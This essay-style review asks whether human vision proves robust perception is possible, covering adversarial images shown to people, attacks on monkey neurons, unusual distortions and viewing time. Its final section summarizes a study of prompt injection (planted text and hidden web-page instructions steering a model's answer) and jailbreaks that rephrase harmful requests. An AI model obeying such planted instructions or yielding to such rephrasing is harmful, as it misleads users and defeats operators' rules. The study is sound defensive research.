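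For most of the targeted images, it seems more plausible that the picture has partly become a picture of something else. This only partly helps the first premise. A robust perceiver shouldn't give the original label at this budget, so the premise has to concern smaller changes, for which there is less evidence. Adversarial training for ordinary photographs commonly uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 3, which allow an RMS change of at most 4 or about 2 out of 255, respectively. If the factor of two holds at that scale, people facing an ℓ2 change of 6 would make errors about as often as the sibling network does at 3, so they would be more robust than the network but not immune.

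### Attacks on an individual viewer

All these experiments used the same images for everyone. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, tried to tailor images to particular people. They used an image generator to draw handwritten digits near the boundary between two classes. In one method, they steered the generator until one network classified the digit as, say, a 3 and another classified it as a 7.

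The researchers excluded 154 of 400 participants who failed attention checks, leaving 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The researchers then adjusted a separate copy of a network to match each person. These copies predicted people's answers about 5 percentage points better than a copy adjusted to the whole group.

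In a last experiment, the researchers put 18 people in pairs. After collecting about 500 answers from each person, they generated about 180 new images per pair, designed to make one person see one digit and the other person see a different one. The two people split between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. Among these splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points.

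These images provide little evidence about robustness to small changes, because there is no original image and no limit on how far the result can differ from it. A digit halfway between a 3 and a 7 is ambiguous, so neither reading is wrong. But the experiment introduces a new threat model, in which the attacker can question the target several hundred times and learn from the answers. Even that little data gave the attacker some control over what each person saw.

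Targeting a particular system can matter a great deal, as Reznik and colleagues found with networks. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust networks disagree, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time (chance level) on images designed against it, but 65% to 72% of the time on images designed against other networks. Testing a network only on images made for other networks would have missed much of its disagreement with people.

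People have only been tested on images optimized for other systems. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each brain may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because individuals are so hard to target. Their results show that a transfer attack is a poor way to rule out such weaknesses, though not that the weaknesses exist.

### Attacks on single sites in a monkey's brain

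Guo and colleagues came closer to a white-box attack by recording from the brain they were attacking. They implanted electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. IT is loosely like the last layer of a network before the final decision. They analyzed 21 recording sites, each of which picks up the activity of neurons near an electrode.

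The researchers began with an adversarially trained network and added a layer to predict the response of each recording site. They used this model to compute images meant to raise or lower one site's response as much as possible, showed each image to the monkey for 100 milliseconds, and counted the electrical spikes that followed. Over six days of recording, they retrained the model on each day's results and computed new attacks for the next day.

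They defined the sensitivity of a site at budget ε as

s(ε) = average over images x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where r is the site's response, δ is the change to the image and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered images. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare spikes per second with the arbitrary numbers inside a network.

Attacks on an ordinary network changed the responses of single units by more than ten times σ on average. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive, as one would expect if biological vision is robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

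The figure for the monkey is a lower bound, because the attacks came from an imperfect model of its brain. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved. The researchers also counted response changes in a way that could understate the average but did not let noise inflate it. They measured the network units with white-box attacks, keeping the best of 100 attempts for each image. A better attack on the monkey could only widen the gap between it and the network units. However, the comparison comes from a few sites in one animal.

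A neural site might respond strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. On average, an ℓ2 change of slightly more than 2.5 (an RMS change of less than 2 out of 255) was enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category excite the site as much as one from its most preferred category. With a limit of 10 on the change, such pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category. In a separate test with a limit of 1, people trying to detect the change were right 51% of the time, close to chance.

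### Robust perception from fragile neurons

Guo and colleagues describe their result as an apparent paradox, because perception seems robust while the neurons behind it are not. They suggest that primate object recognition may not be robust after all, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox, because one would arise only if IT represented an object's category with a few specialized neurons, so that changing one of them changed what the animal sees. They assume that the images didn't fool the monkey, and conclude that the category must depend on many neurons together. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

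A simple model shows why robust perception doesn't require robust neurons. Suppose a later brain area averages the responses of 100 neurons, all of which respond more strongly to dogs than to cats. Each neuron is most sensitive to small changes to the image in one particular direction. If these directions are all at right angles to each other, an attacker has to divide the change among them, and can shift the average by at most a tenth as much as a single neuron's response. In general, the maximum shift is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of neurons. Averaging doesn't shrink the difference between the responses to dogs and cats, because all the neurons share it. But if the neurons are all most sensitive in the same direction, averaging gives no protection.

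Robust neurons also don't guarantee robust decisions. Suppose a decision depends on which of two neurons fires faster, and they fire at 100 and 98 spikes per second. An attack that lowers the first rate by 2% and raises the second by 2% reverses the decision, even though neither rate has changed much.

The logical point is correct, so the recordings alone can't refute the first premise. But Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey still recognized the pictures, which the experiment didn't test. The recordings do undermine one common engineering approach based on the first premise, which is to seek robustness by copying the responses of individual IT neurons. Those neurons are no more robust than the parts of existing networks.

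A rough comparison suggests that something protects perception. An ℓ2 change of about 2.5 can reverse a single site's preference, while the changes that reversed 90% of people's answers had a budget of 30, twelve times as large. But part of this difference must come from the attacks. Guo and colleagues fitted their model to one monkey's neurons for six days, whereas Gaziv and colleagues used a network that had never learned from human answers. A budget below 30 may also have been enough to fool most people most of the time. To close the gap, Guo and colleagues propose a behavioral experiment that improves its attack from day to day, as theirs did.

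### Steering groups of neurons

If perception depends on many neurons together, an attacker would have to change the activity of many of them at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried this on a small scale. They recorded the responses of typically ten IT sites to natural images, fitted an adversarially trained network to them overnight, and showed the monkey newly computed images the next day. They aimed to shift the sites' combined activity in a chosen direction, for example by raising the responses of five sites together, while leaving the rest of the pattern unchanged. They ran six experiments on three monkeys.

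Each site's usual range spans about four units of its normal variation. The typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 of these units, which was 2.6 times the size of the side effects. In one test on a single site, unaltered pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones averaged 514. The method also worked on sequences of image crops that imitated the eye's movements over a natural scene.

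An attacker therefore doesn't need to divide the budget among separate attacks on each site, at least for groups of about ten sites. This weakens the explanation that perception is robust because fragile neurons are sensitive in different directions. But IT has roughly 10 million neurons, and the experiment can't show whether an attacker could steer enough of them to change what the animal perceives. The network predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, so an attacker would have to know in advance which picture the target would see.

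One of their simulations indicates how much effectiveness a transfer attack can lose. The researchers replaced the monkey with units from the same network they used as their model, and fitted the model to those units as they would to a brain. Even when they fitted it with as much data as ImageNet, which has over a million labeled photographs, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. Real brains differ from the model in more ways than those units do, so experiments on brains probably understate how far a white-box attack could push them.

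Other recent work also favors adversarially trained networks for this purpose. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes attacks that alter images to change the responses of network models of human brain regions. The alterations looked like noise with ordinary networks, but with adversarially trained ones they were larger, transferred well to other models, and had a recognizable meaning. Those aimed at the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, made pictures look more or less like a face. Transfer between models is weaker evidence than a recording from a brain, but Reznik and colleagues cite experiments by Prince and colleagues (2026) that found stronger control of neurons with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones.

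In the 2025 monkey experiments, the changes to the images were nearly invisible to the researchers but drove IT into states it rarely enters. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same perception. If so, large disturbances in these neurons could leave what the animal sees unchanged, which would support the idea that robust perception can arise from fragile neurons. However, the researchers didn't ask the monkeys to identify the pictures, and they leave the effect on perception for future work.

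An earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2020) did measure behavior. They altered images using a network fitted to face-selective neurons in monkeys, and both monkeys and people shifted their answers as the network predicted. But according to Guo and colleagues, the ℓ2 changes were between 21.4 and 43, large enough for people to see clearly and to raise the same doubt about whether the pictures now showed something else.

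## The tasks and distortions on which people are robust

Most experiments on human viewers ask people to name something familiar, such as a dog, a crab or a handwritten digit. This leads to the objection that human robustness is narrow, because people may recognize familiar objects under familiar changes, such as noise or poor light, without being robust in general.

Human robustness could be limited to certain tasks, distortions or kinds of pictures. A person who can name the dog in a blurred photograph may be unable to judge how far away it is, or to recognize it when strips of the photograph have been shifted out of place. Someone who can recognize the dog despite either distortion may still be unable to interpret a chest X-ray distorted in the same ways.

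### Noise, blur and contrast

For several years, people did far better than networks on distorted pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos recount a 2018 study in which Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three networks on 13 kinds of distortion, with 16 possible answers. Under uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, people got 50% to 60% of the pictures right at a noise level where all three networks did no better than chance. People also did much better on pictures that had lost their fine detail, as in blur, and on pictures that kept only fine detail.

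Training a network on a distortion made it better than people at handling that distortion, but barely helped it with others. Networks trained on several distortions, including rotation, low contrast and random black and white dots, still couldn't cope with uniform noise. The human participants had presumably never practiced on uniform noise either, so their robustness seemed more general than the networks'.

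By 2021 much of this gap had closed. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave more than 85,000 answers on 17 sets of images. Networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human accuracy, and two of them beat people on average, though none came close on blur. Adversarially trained networks did particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast pictures. Resisting small computed changes is evidently a different ability from resisting everyday distortions, so people's success with noisy photographs is weak evidence that they would resist optimized attacks.

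Equal accuracy can also hide different mistakes. Researchers check for this with a measure called error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two viewers who each get 90% of pictures right would agree in this sense on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. In the 2021 comparison, even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

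People in these studies saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to suppress further processing in the brain (*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, 2026). They would probably have scored higher with more time.

### Distortions chosen to be new to machines

A network trained on billions of internet pictures has already seen many blurred and noisy ones, so a good score on such pictures may only reflect practice. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever appear online:

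- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar color.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short colored strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colors.
- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with pieces of other photographs.

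Each distortion came in five strengths. Nineteen people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, with a cash bonus for high scores. The researchers also tested 58 vision networks and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the network with the highest overall score.

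| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

People are competitive with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the three distortions that scramble the picture, and the best person beats both models on all three. The models are ahead on the other three distortions, sometimes by a wide margin. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

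Some of the machines' lead may come from the background rather than the object. The stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks identify many of these pictures from what remains visible around it. A network that answers "boat" because it detects water would fail on a boat in a garage. This explanation works less well for the checkerboard, which hides nothing.

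When the researchers trained one network on 336,000 pictures with these six distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to about 88%. Most of the pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify the category, but people often couldn't use it.

These results undermine the claim that people are generally better than machines at seeing through unfamiliar distortions. They provide little evidence about optimized attacks, since nobody computed the six distortions to fool a particular viewer. A network could score 97% on the checkerboard and still be easily misled by a faint pattern computed to fool it.

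### Broken outlines and silhouettes

People can often recognize an object from scattered pieces of its outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, showed 50 people drawings of everyday objects made of short lines or dots, for 200 milliseconds each, and offered 12 possible answers. They varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Human accuracy roughly followed the formula

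accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51

where x is the percentage of fragments shown. For networks without any extra training on the task, the formula was 0.04 ln(x) − 0.03. With 35% of the fragments, these give about 52% for people and 11% for the networks, and with all the fragments, 83% and 15%. Guessing would give about 8%.

GPT-4o was the exception, scoring close to people. The researchers also gave 1,038 networks a little training on similar drawings and found that the amount of data in a network's original training predicted its accuracy well (a correlation of 0.81). The network's design mattered much less. They suggest that the ability to join up fragments may be learned from large amounts of data and need not be built in. If they are right, human vision shows that the ability is possible, but engineers don't have to copy the brain to reproduce it.

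More recent models do even better on filled black silhouettes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had named in an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues. The people averaged 71.9% correct, and 34 of the models did better. Only four of those 34 made errors as consistent with people's as people's errors were with one another.

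The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. Wichmann and Geirhos state that all their group's behavioral experiments limited viewing to 200 milliseconds, whereas the models had no such limit. The models' advantage on shapes alone is still surprising, because researchers had long considered reliance on shape a human strength and reliance on texture a weakness of networks.

### Questions other than "what is it?"

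On some visual tasks, people remain far ahead of recent models. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the inconsistency in a scene 79% to 87% of the time, depending on how many labels they had to choose from. GPT-5 found it 24% to 38% of the time, depending on the number of labels and the model's settings. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an even larger gap on 85 questions of 17 kinds, such as counting matching silhouettes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

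Human vision is therefore good at much more than naming objects. These tests measure whether people can answer difficult questions about a picture, but not whether they would still answer correctly if the picture were altered to mislead them. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with pictures altered in this way before extending the first premise to these tasks.

Other tasks show how limited human perception can be. *DistortBench* (2026) asked three people to identify the type of distortion in each of 256 pictures, which covered 27 types. When at least two agreed, their shared answer was right 65.7% of the time. They recognized all 16 rotated pictures, but only six of nine contrast changes and six of 16 cases of white noise. The numbers are small, but they illustrate how narrow a skill can be, since people who can easily name a dog through noise may be unable to identify the noise.

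People are better than models at judging how a picture has been rotated. *RotBench* (2025) found that leading models that accept both pictures and text almost always recognized when a picture was upright, and usually recognized when it was upside down. All of them had trouble telling a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one. This is not evidence that rotation would make the models misname objects, because naming an object is a different skill from judging which way its picture has been turned.

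People also depend on familiar kinds of input. They find faces much harder to recognize upside down, and they often miss a large change to a scene if something briefly interrupts their view. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that people are bad at recognizing objects in photographic negatives and in pictures with shuffled color channels. A program can reverse either change exactly, because neither removes any information.

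Covering part of an object is an easier test if enough of it remains visible. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people scored 93.0% on original pictures and 87.1% when other objects partly blocked the view. They judged whether things were the same or different, so their scores aren't comparable with the 29% that people averaged on the sticker pictures. Calling people "robust to occlusion" would be misleading without saying how much is hidden.

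### Whether illusions are human adversarial examples

Illusions are the best-known failures of human sight, and some people cite them to argue that human vision has blind spots like those of neural networks. Borji disagrees. He regards human vision as proof that a perceiver can resist attacks and also do well on new kinds of input, and he gives four reasons why illusions don't undermine it:

- Human vision isn't perfectly robust, but it is much more robust than current machines, especially at recognizing objects.
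- Creating an illusion takes skill and effort, while a single calculated step can often fool a network.
- The visual system gave up a little accuracy on a tiny fraction of images to gain great reliability on the rest. Adversarial examples are common and can cause costly mistakes.
- Different illusions exploit different functions of the brain, such as motion processing and attention, and today's vision systems perform fewer functions.

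The claim that human vision is more robust than machine vision was reasonable in 2022 but now needs qualification. Li and colleagues found several distortions on which networks do much better than people. The claim may still hold for small optimized changes to an image, where people seemed about twice as robust as an adversarially trained network in experiments by Gaziv and colleagues.

Illusions are hard to create partly because nobody has the parameters of a brain. Using a neural network as a substitute, Gaziv and colleagues could compute images within minutes that changed most people's answers. Some of those images may have come to show something else, so they aren't a clean counterexample to human robustness, but they do show that images can now be made to deceive people without an artist.

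Borji's argument about the tradeoffs of reliability is the most interesting of the four. A few bad images matter little if a viewer meets them by chance, but an attacker can choose to show nothing else. Adversarial examples for networks are also very rare among random changes to an image. They are dangerous because almost every photograph has one close to it, which, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, isn't true of any known illusion. This is a better reason for treating adversarial examples and illusions differently than rarity or the skill required to make them.

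The argument about brain functions may even count against optimism. Borji suggests that more complicated models might have more adversarial examples. If so, a machine that matched the full range of human vision could be vulnerable to new kinds of deception, and human success at naming objects wouldn't show that it could resist them.

A drawing designed to make two equal lines look unequal is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but not under a definition that requires a small change to an arbitrary image. Most familiar illusions affect judgments of length, brightness or motion, and don't change how people name objects. They are good evidence that human robustness is limited to certain tasks, but poor evidence that people fail to name objects robustly.

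### Pictures that a network still recognizes and people don't

An ordinary attack changes a network's answer while people still see the original object. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse, in which a large change ruins the picture for people but leaves the network's answer the same. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ > ε and f(x′) = y

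where x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the network. Here ε is the smallest change allowed, not the largest. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to keep the network's error low, and pushes the image further from the original whenever the total change is too small.

In a July 2026 pilot, five people gave 260 answers about altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, with "cannot tell" as an option. They named 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly, which fell to 63% at an ℓ2 change of 5 and 37% at 8. At 16, they named 8% correctly and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, but these two figures come from only 12 answers. The network stayed at 100% throughout.

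The network scored perfectly because the attack was designed to preserve its answer and Borji kept only the pictures on which the attack succeeded. The gap of 92 percentage points at the largest change therefore measures how badly human recognition fails.

Human accuracy falls about as much with random noise as with computed changes of the same size. Random noise reduced it to 50% at size 5 and 5% at size 16, and the pilot was too small to distinguish these results from those for the computed changes. Most likely, people couldn't make out the images through so much interference.

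The noise results also show that human robustness has a limit even when the changes are random rather than adversarial. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 change of 5 is an RMS change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is close to the RMS change for a budget of 30 on a 224-by-224 picture, where random changes don't trouble people. People may tolerate noise better in the larger picture because the object covers many more pixels, which lets them average out the noise. A claim that people withstand a certain amount of noise is therefore incomplete without the size of the picture.

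Borji also used other networks as substitutes for people. When the changes were largest, a second network recognized 48.5% of the computed pictures but only 14.5% of those with random noise, which he takes as evidence that the computed structure matters. But people recognized only 8% of such computed pictures, so this network was a poor substitute. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, recognized pictures with computed changes better than those with noise on CIFAR-10, but worse on larger photographs.

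The network is right about these pictures, and people are wrong, if the original label is the standard. But viewers agree that the pictures no longer show anything, and their agreement seems a better standard for a picture that has dissolved into colored noise. By that standard, the network is wrong to answer with nearly complete confidence.

By that standard, it was useful for people to say they couldn't tell. Checks based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered pictures. A check on its internal activity flagged all of them until Borji adjusted the attack to evade it. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks also failed, keeping its original answer on every altered picture. Robustness tests that give credit only for unchanged answers would miss this failure.

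### How far a narrow proof goes

If people can name everyday objects under a certain kind of distortion, a machine that does the same must be possible, even if people are very bad at judging brightness or reading scans. Those weaknesses count only against the broader conclusion that, because people can name distorted objects, robust perception in general is possible.

Human vision adds evidence that robust perception is achievable only where people still outperform machines, as they may with small optimized changes. It isn't needed to show that a perceiver can cope with a luminance checkerboard, for example, because a network already does so with 97% accuracy.

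Driving includes some tasks on which people are robust. Recognizing a pedestrian or a stop sign through blur, in poor light or behind an obstacle is close to what the experiments test. Borji points out that someone who tampers with a traffic sign doesn't need to hide the change from people. A driver would probably still recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so it should be possible to build a machine that does too. Driving also requires estimating distance and speed and paying constant attention to a changing scene, and robustness at naming objects is not evidence of robustness at those tasks.

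In content filtering, people are robust at deciding whether a picture shows a gun or a naked body, even if the uploader has added noise or covered part of it. Deciding whether a photograph is real is a different task. People noticed the edits in the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, but other experiments found them poor at detecting small adversarial changes. Human vision is therefore a poor existence proof for a filter that must detect altered or computer-generated pictures.

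Medical images are mostly outside the range of tasks on which people are known to be robust. People without medical training can't read most scans, so their robustness on them can't be measured. Radiologists can read them, but the experiments described here tested people on animals, digits and household objects. Relying on outlines helps people recognize a banana even when its texture changes, but it may help little when a diagnosis depends on a faint difference in texture. An existence proof for medical imaging would require testing radiologists on deliberately altered scans.

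## The time that robust perception takes

An ordinary image classifier does a fixed amount of computation on each picture, whereas a person can keep looking and thinking. This raises the objection that people may resist altered images only because they can look for longer. If so, human vision shows that a slow perceiver can be robust, but leaves open whether a single-pass classifier can be.

The objection doesn't apply to every comparison. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, people saw each distorted picture for only 200 milliseconds and still outperformed the networks of 2018. The objection applies best to the everyday observation that adversarial pictures don't fool people, because people have usually had plenty of time to look at them.

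### Feedforward and recurrent processing

Signals from the eyes pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to IT, where Guo and colleagues made their recordings. In feedforward processing, each area passes signals on to the next in a single sweep. In recurrent processing, neurons within an area also influence each other, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* notes that almost every cortical area that receives signals from another also sends signals back. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the visual cortex has many times more feedback than feedforward connections. The networks they attacked had no feedback connections.

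*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research on the timing of visual processing. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, processing is mainly feedforward. Recurrent processing within the visual system follows, and exchanges with other parts of the brain probably begin after at least 150 milliseconds. The boundaries between these stages are approximate. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that feedback from one visual area can reach the area just below it in the visual hierarchy within 10 milliseconds. In natural viewing, the eyes also jump to a new spot every 200 to 250 milliseconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, so a longer look lets people see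 several parts of an object in fine detail.

Researchers can't switch off feedback in a volunteer's brain, so they follow the picture with a noise pattern, as Elsayed and colleagues did. This technique, called backward masking, is thought to disrupt recurrent processing of the picture while leaving most of the first sweep intact. Without a mask, the brain can keep working on a picture after it disappears, so one shown for 100 milliseconds may be processed for much longer.

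A single sweep is enough for a lot of everyday recognition. *Beyond core object recognition* describes behavioral, neural and modeling evidence that people and monkeys largely rely on this sweep to recognize objects despite changes in position and size. Recognizing partly hidden objects seems to require more than a single sweep. The brain may also need longer to recognize images shown very briefly. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, briefer viewing cut the first sweep short, and information about the object's category emerged later in high-level visual areas.

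### Images that the brain solves late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, looked for signs of recurrent processing in monkeys. They reasoned that if recurrence is important for recognizing objects, primates should outperform networks that lack it. They recorded from IT and compared the activity with that of feedforward networks. When the neurons began responding, the networks predicted about half of the variation in their responses to images, but they predicted less than 20% of it between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. For many of the difficult images, the object's identity could first be read from the neurons during this later period.

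This is good evidence that the brain does something useful that the networks don't, and recurrence is the obvious candidate. The evidence for recurrence itself is less direct, because a slower feedforward route could also produce a late answer. A follow-up study, reported in Neuroscience News as *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, found that monkeys need fast recurrent processing through part of the prefrontal cortex to recognize objects reliably. In both studies, "robust" recognition means getting difficult pictures right, not resisting images that an attacker has computed.

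Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measure how difficult a picture is for people by its minimum viewing time, the shortest flash people need to name the object. The Decoder reports that they showed pictures from two standard collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet, for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. It also reports that existing collections often show objects so clearly that people and machines recognize them easily. Such collections are a poor test of the objection, since people don't need extra time for most of the pictures. Mayo suggests in AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) that the brain may have complex circuits that current models lack, and that this difference may be visible only with challenging images.

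### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka and colleagues measured how much people gain from extra time. They took 3D computer models of 51 everyday objects, such as a violin and a stretcher, and made pictures of them upright and rotated into odd positions. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. After each picture, participants saw half a second of flickering noise as a mask, then chose between two names for the object. Everyone later repeated the test with no time limit, taking about two seconds per picture on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

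| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With a 40-millisecond view, people recognized rotated objects about as poorly as the vision networks did. Unlimited time raised their accuracy by 29 percentage points on rotated objects but only 8 on upright ones. Most of the gain came between 40 and 150 milliseconds, which is too short for people to look around the picture. The gain could come from recurrent processing, or from the brain collecting more information and averaging out noise. Ollikka and colleagues consider both explanations and point out that recurrent circuits may do the averaging. They also cite a 1985 study by Jolicoeur, in which the time people took to name a sketch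 grew in proportion to how far it was turned from upright.

The gain from 150 milliseconds to unlimited time is harder to interpret, because people in the unlimited test had already seen the picture once, and seeing the two names alongside it may have helped them make sense of it. The comparison is also a little unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network. On the other rotated pictures, the vision networks averaged 80%, while people with unlimited time were still nearly perfect.

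The hurried viewers and the vision networks had similar scores but tended to fail on different pictures. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while people given 40 milliseconds had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade of similar shape. This suggests that time isn't the only difference between people and networks, because if it were, hurrying people should have made them fail where networks do.

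Gemini 1.5 Flash scored nearly as well as people who had unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues had asked it to answer in one or two words, so it could not write out any reasoning. They suggest that it may have used the two names to reinterpret the picture, or learned from different data. Either way, a machine can recognize objects in unusual poses without much extra computation per picture, even if people need time to do it.

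### Why extra time defeats some attacks but not others

The evidence about adversarial images seems contradictory. Elsayed and colleagues misled people who saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, but judged that the same changes generally don't mislead a viewer with no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect of their images changed little when viewing times ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

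A simple model of how people gather evidence shows how both can be true. Suppose a viewer receives a stream of noisy evidence for and against the correct answer and averages it. The chance of a mistake is then

error = Φ( −(m − a) √t / σ )

where m is the strength of the evidence for the correct answer, a is the amount by which the attack weakens it, t is the viewing time and σ is the amount of noise. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Extra time reduces the effect of noise, but it does not change the sign of m − a.

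If m and σ are both 1, a viewer with one unit of time makes mistakes on 16% of unaltered pictures. A weak attack with a = 0.3 raises this to 24%. With nine times as long, the error rates fall to 0.1% on unaltered pictures and 2% on attacked ones, so the attack has almost stopped working. Under a strong attack with a = 1.5, more time only makes the viewer more certain of the wrong answer, and the error rate rises from 69% to 93%.

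The images that Elsayed and colleagues used seem closer to the weak attack. Their faint patterns disturbed edges and textures but left most of the original object's features visible. People took longer on average to answer when a picture contained an attack, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that features of the original class and the attacker's class may have competed, which would be consistent with viewers weighing conflicting evidence.

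The images that Gaziv and colleagues computed on adversarially trained networks seem closer to the strong attack. Many of them probably contained recognizable parts of another animal, such as a crab's claws, which would still look like claws after a longer look. The model predicts that more time should make such an attack more effective, unless viewers have already decided what they see. They probably had, because the main experiment used no mask and set no time limit for answering. If the timing tests were similar, people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds could think about it for almost as long as those who saw it for 800.

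The two experiments therefore differed in the attacks, viewing times and amounts of processing they tested. Neither gives a good estimate of how much protection extra time gives people. The direct evidence from Elsayed and colleagues is particularly thin. It consists of their own judgment and a survey of 13 people about one altered picture of a spider. Four of the six people who saw that picture only briefly had taken the spider for a snake.

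Veerabadran and colleagues' later test without a time limit also suggests that more time doesn't remove the whole effect. The attack still raised errors by 4.6 percentage points, at the low end of the range estimated for brief viewing. A much clearer test would show both types of image to the same people for between 40 milliseconds and several seconds, with and without a mask.

### Machines that think for longer about text

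For a machine, the counterpart of a longer look is more inference-time computation, the computation a trained model uses on each input. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, so users can increase this computation by letting them write more.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) tested whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack, without training them against the attacks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker could write anything. The attacker might try to persuade the model to answer "42", for example. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. Results were similar when the attacker hid instructions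 in a web page the model was reading.

Extra reasoning helped less when the rules were unclear. Attackers seeking harmful information could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and more reasoning didn't prevent this. Forty people who tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed.

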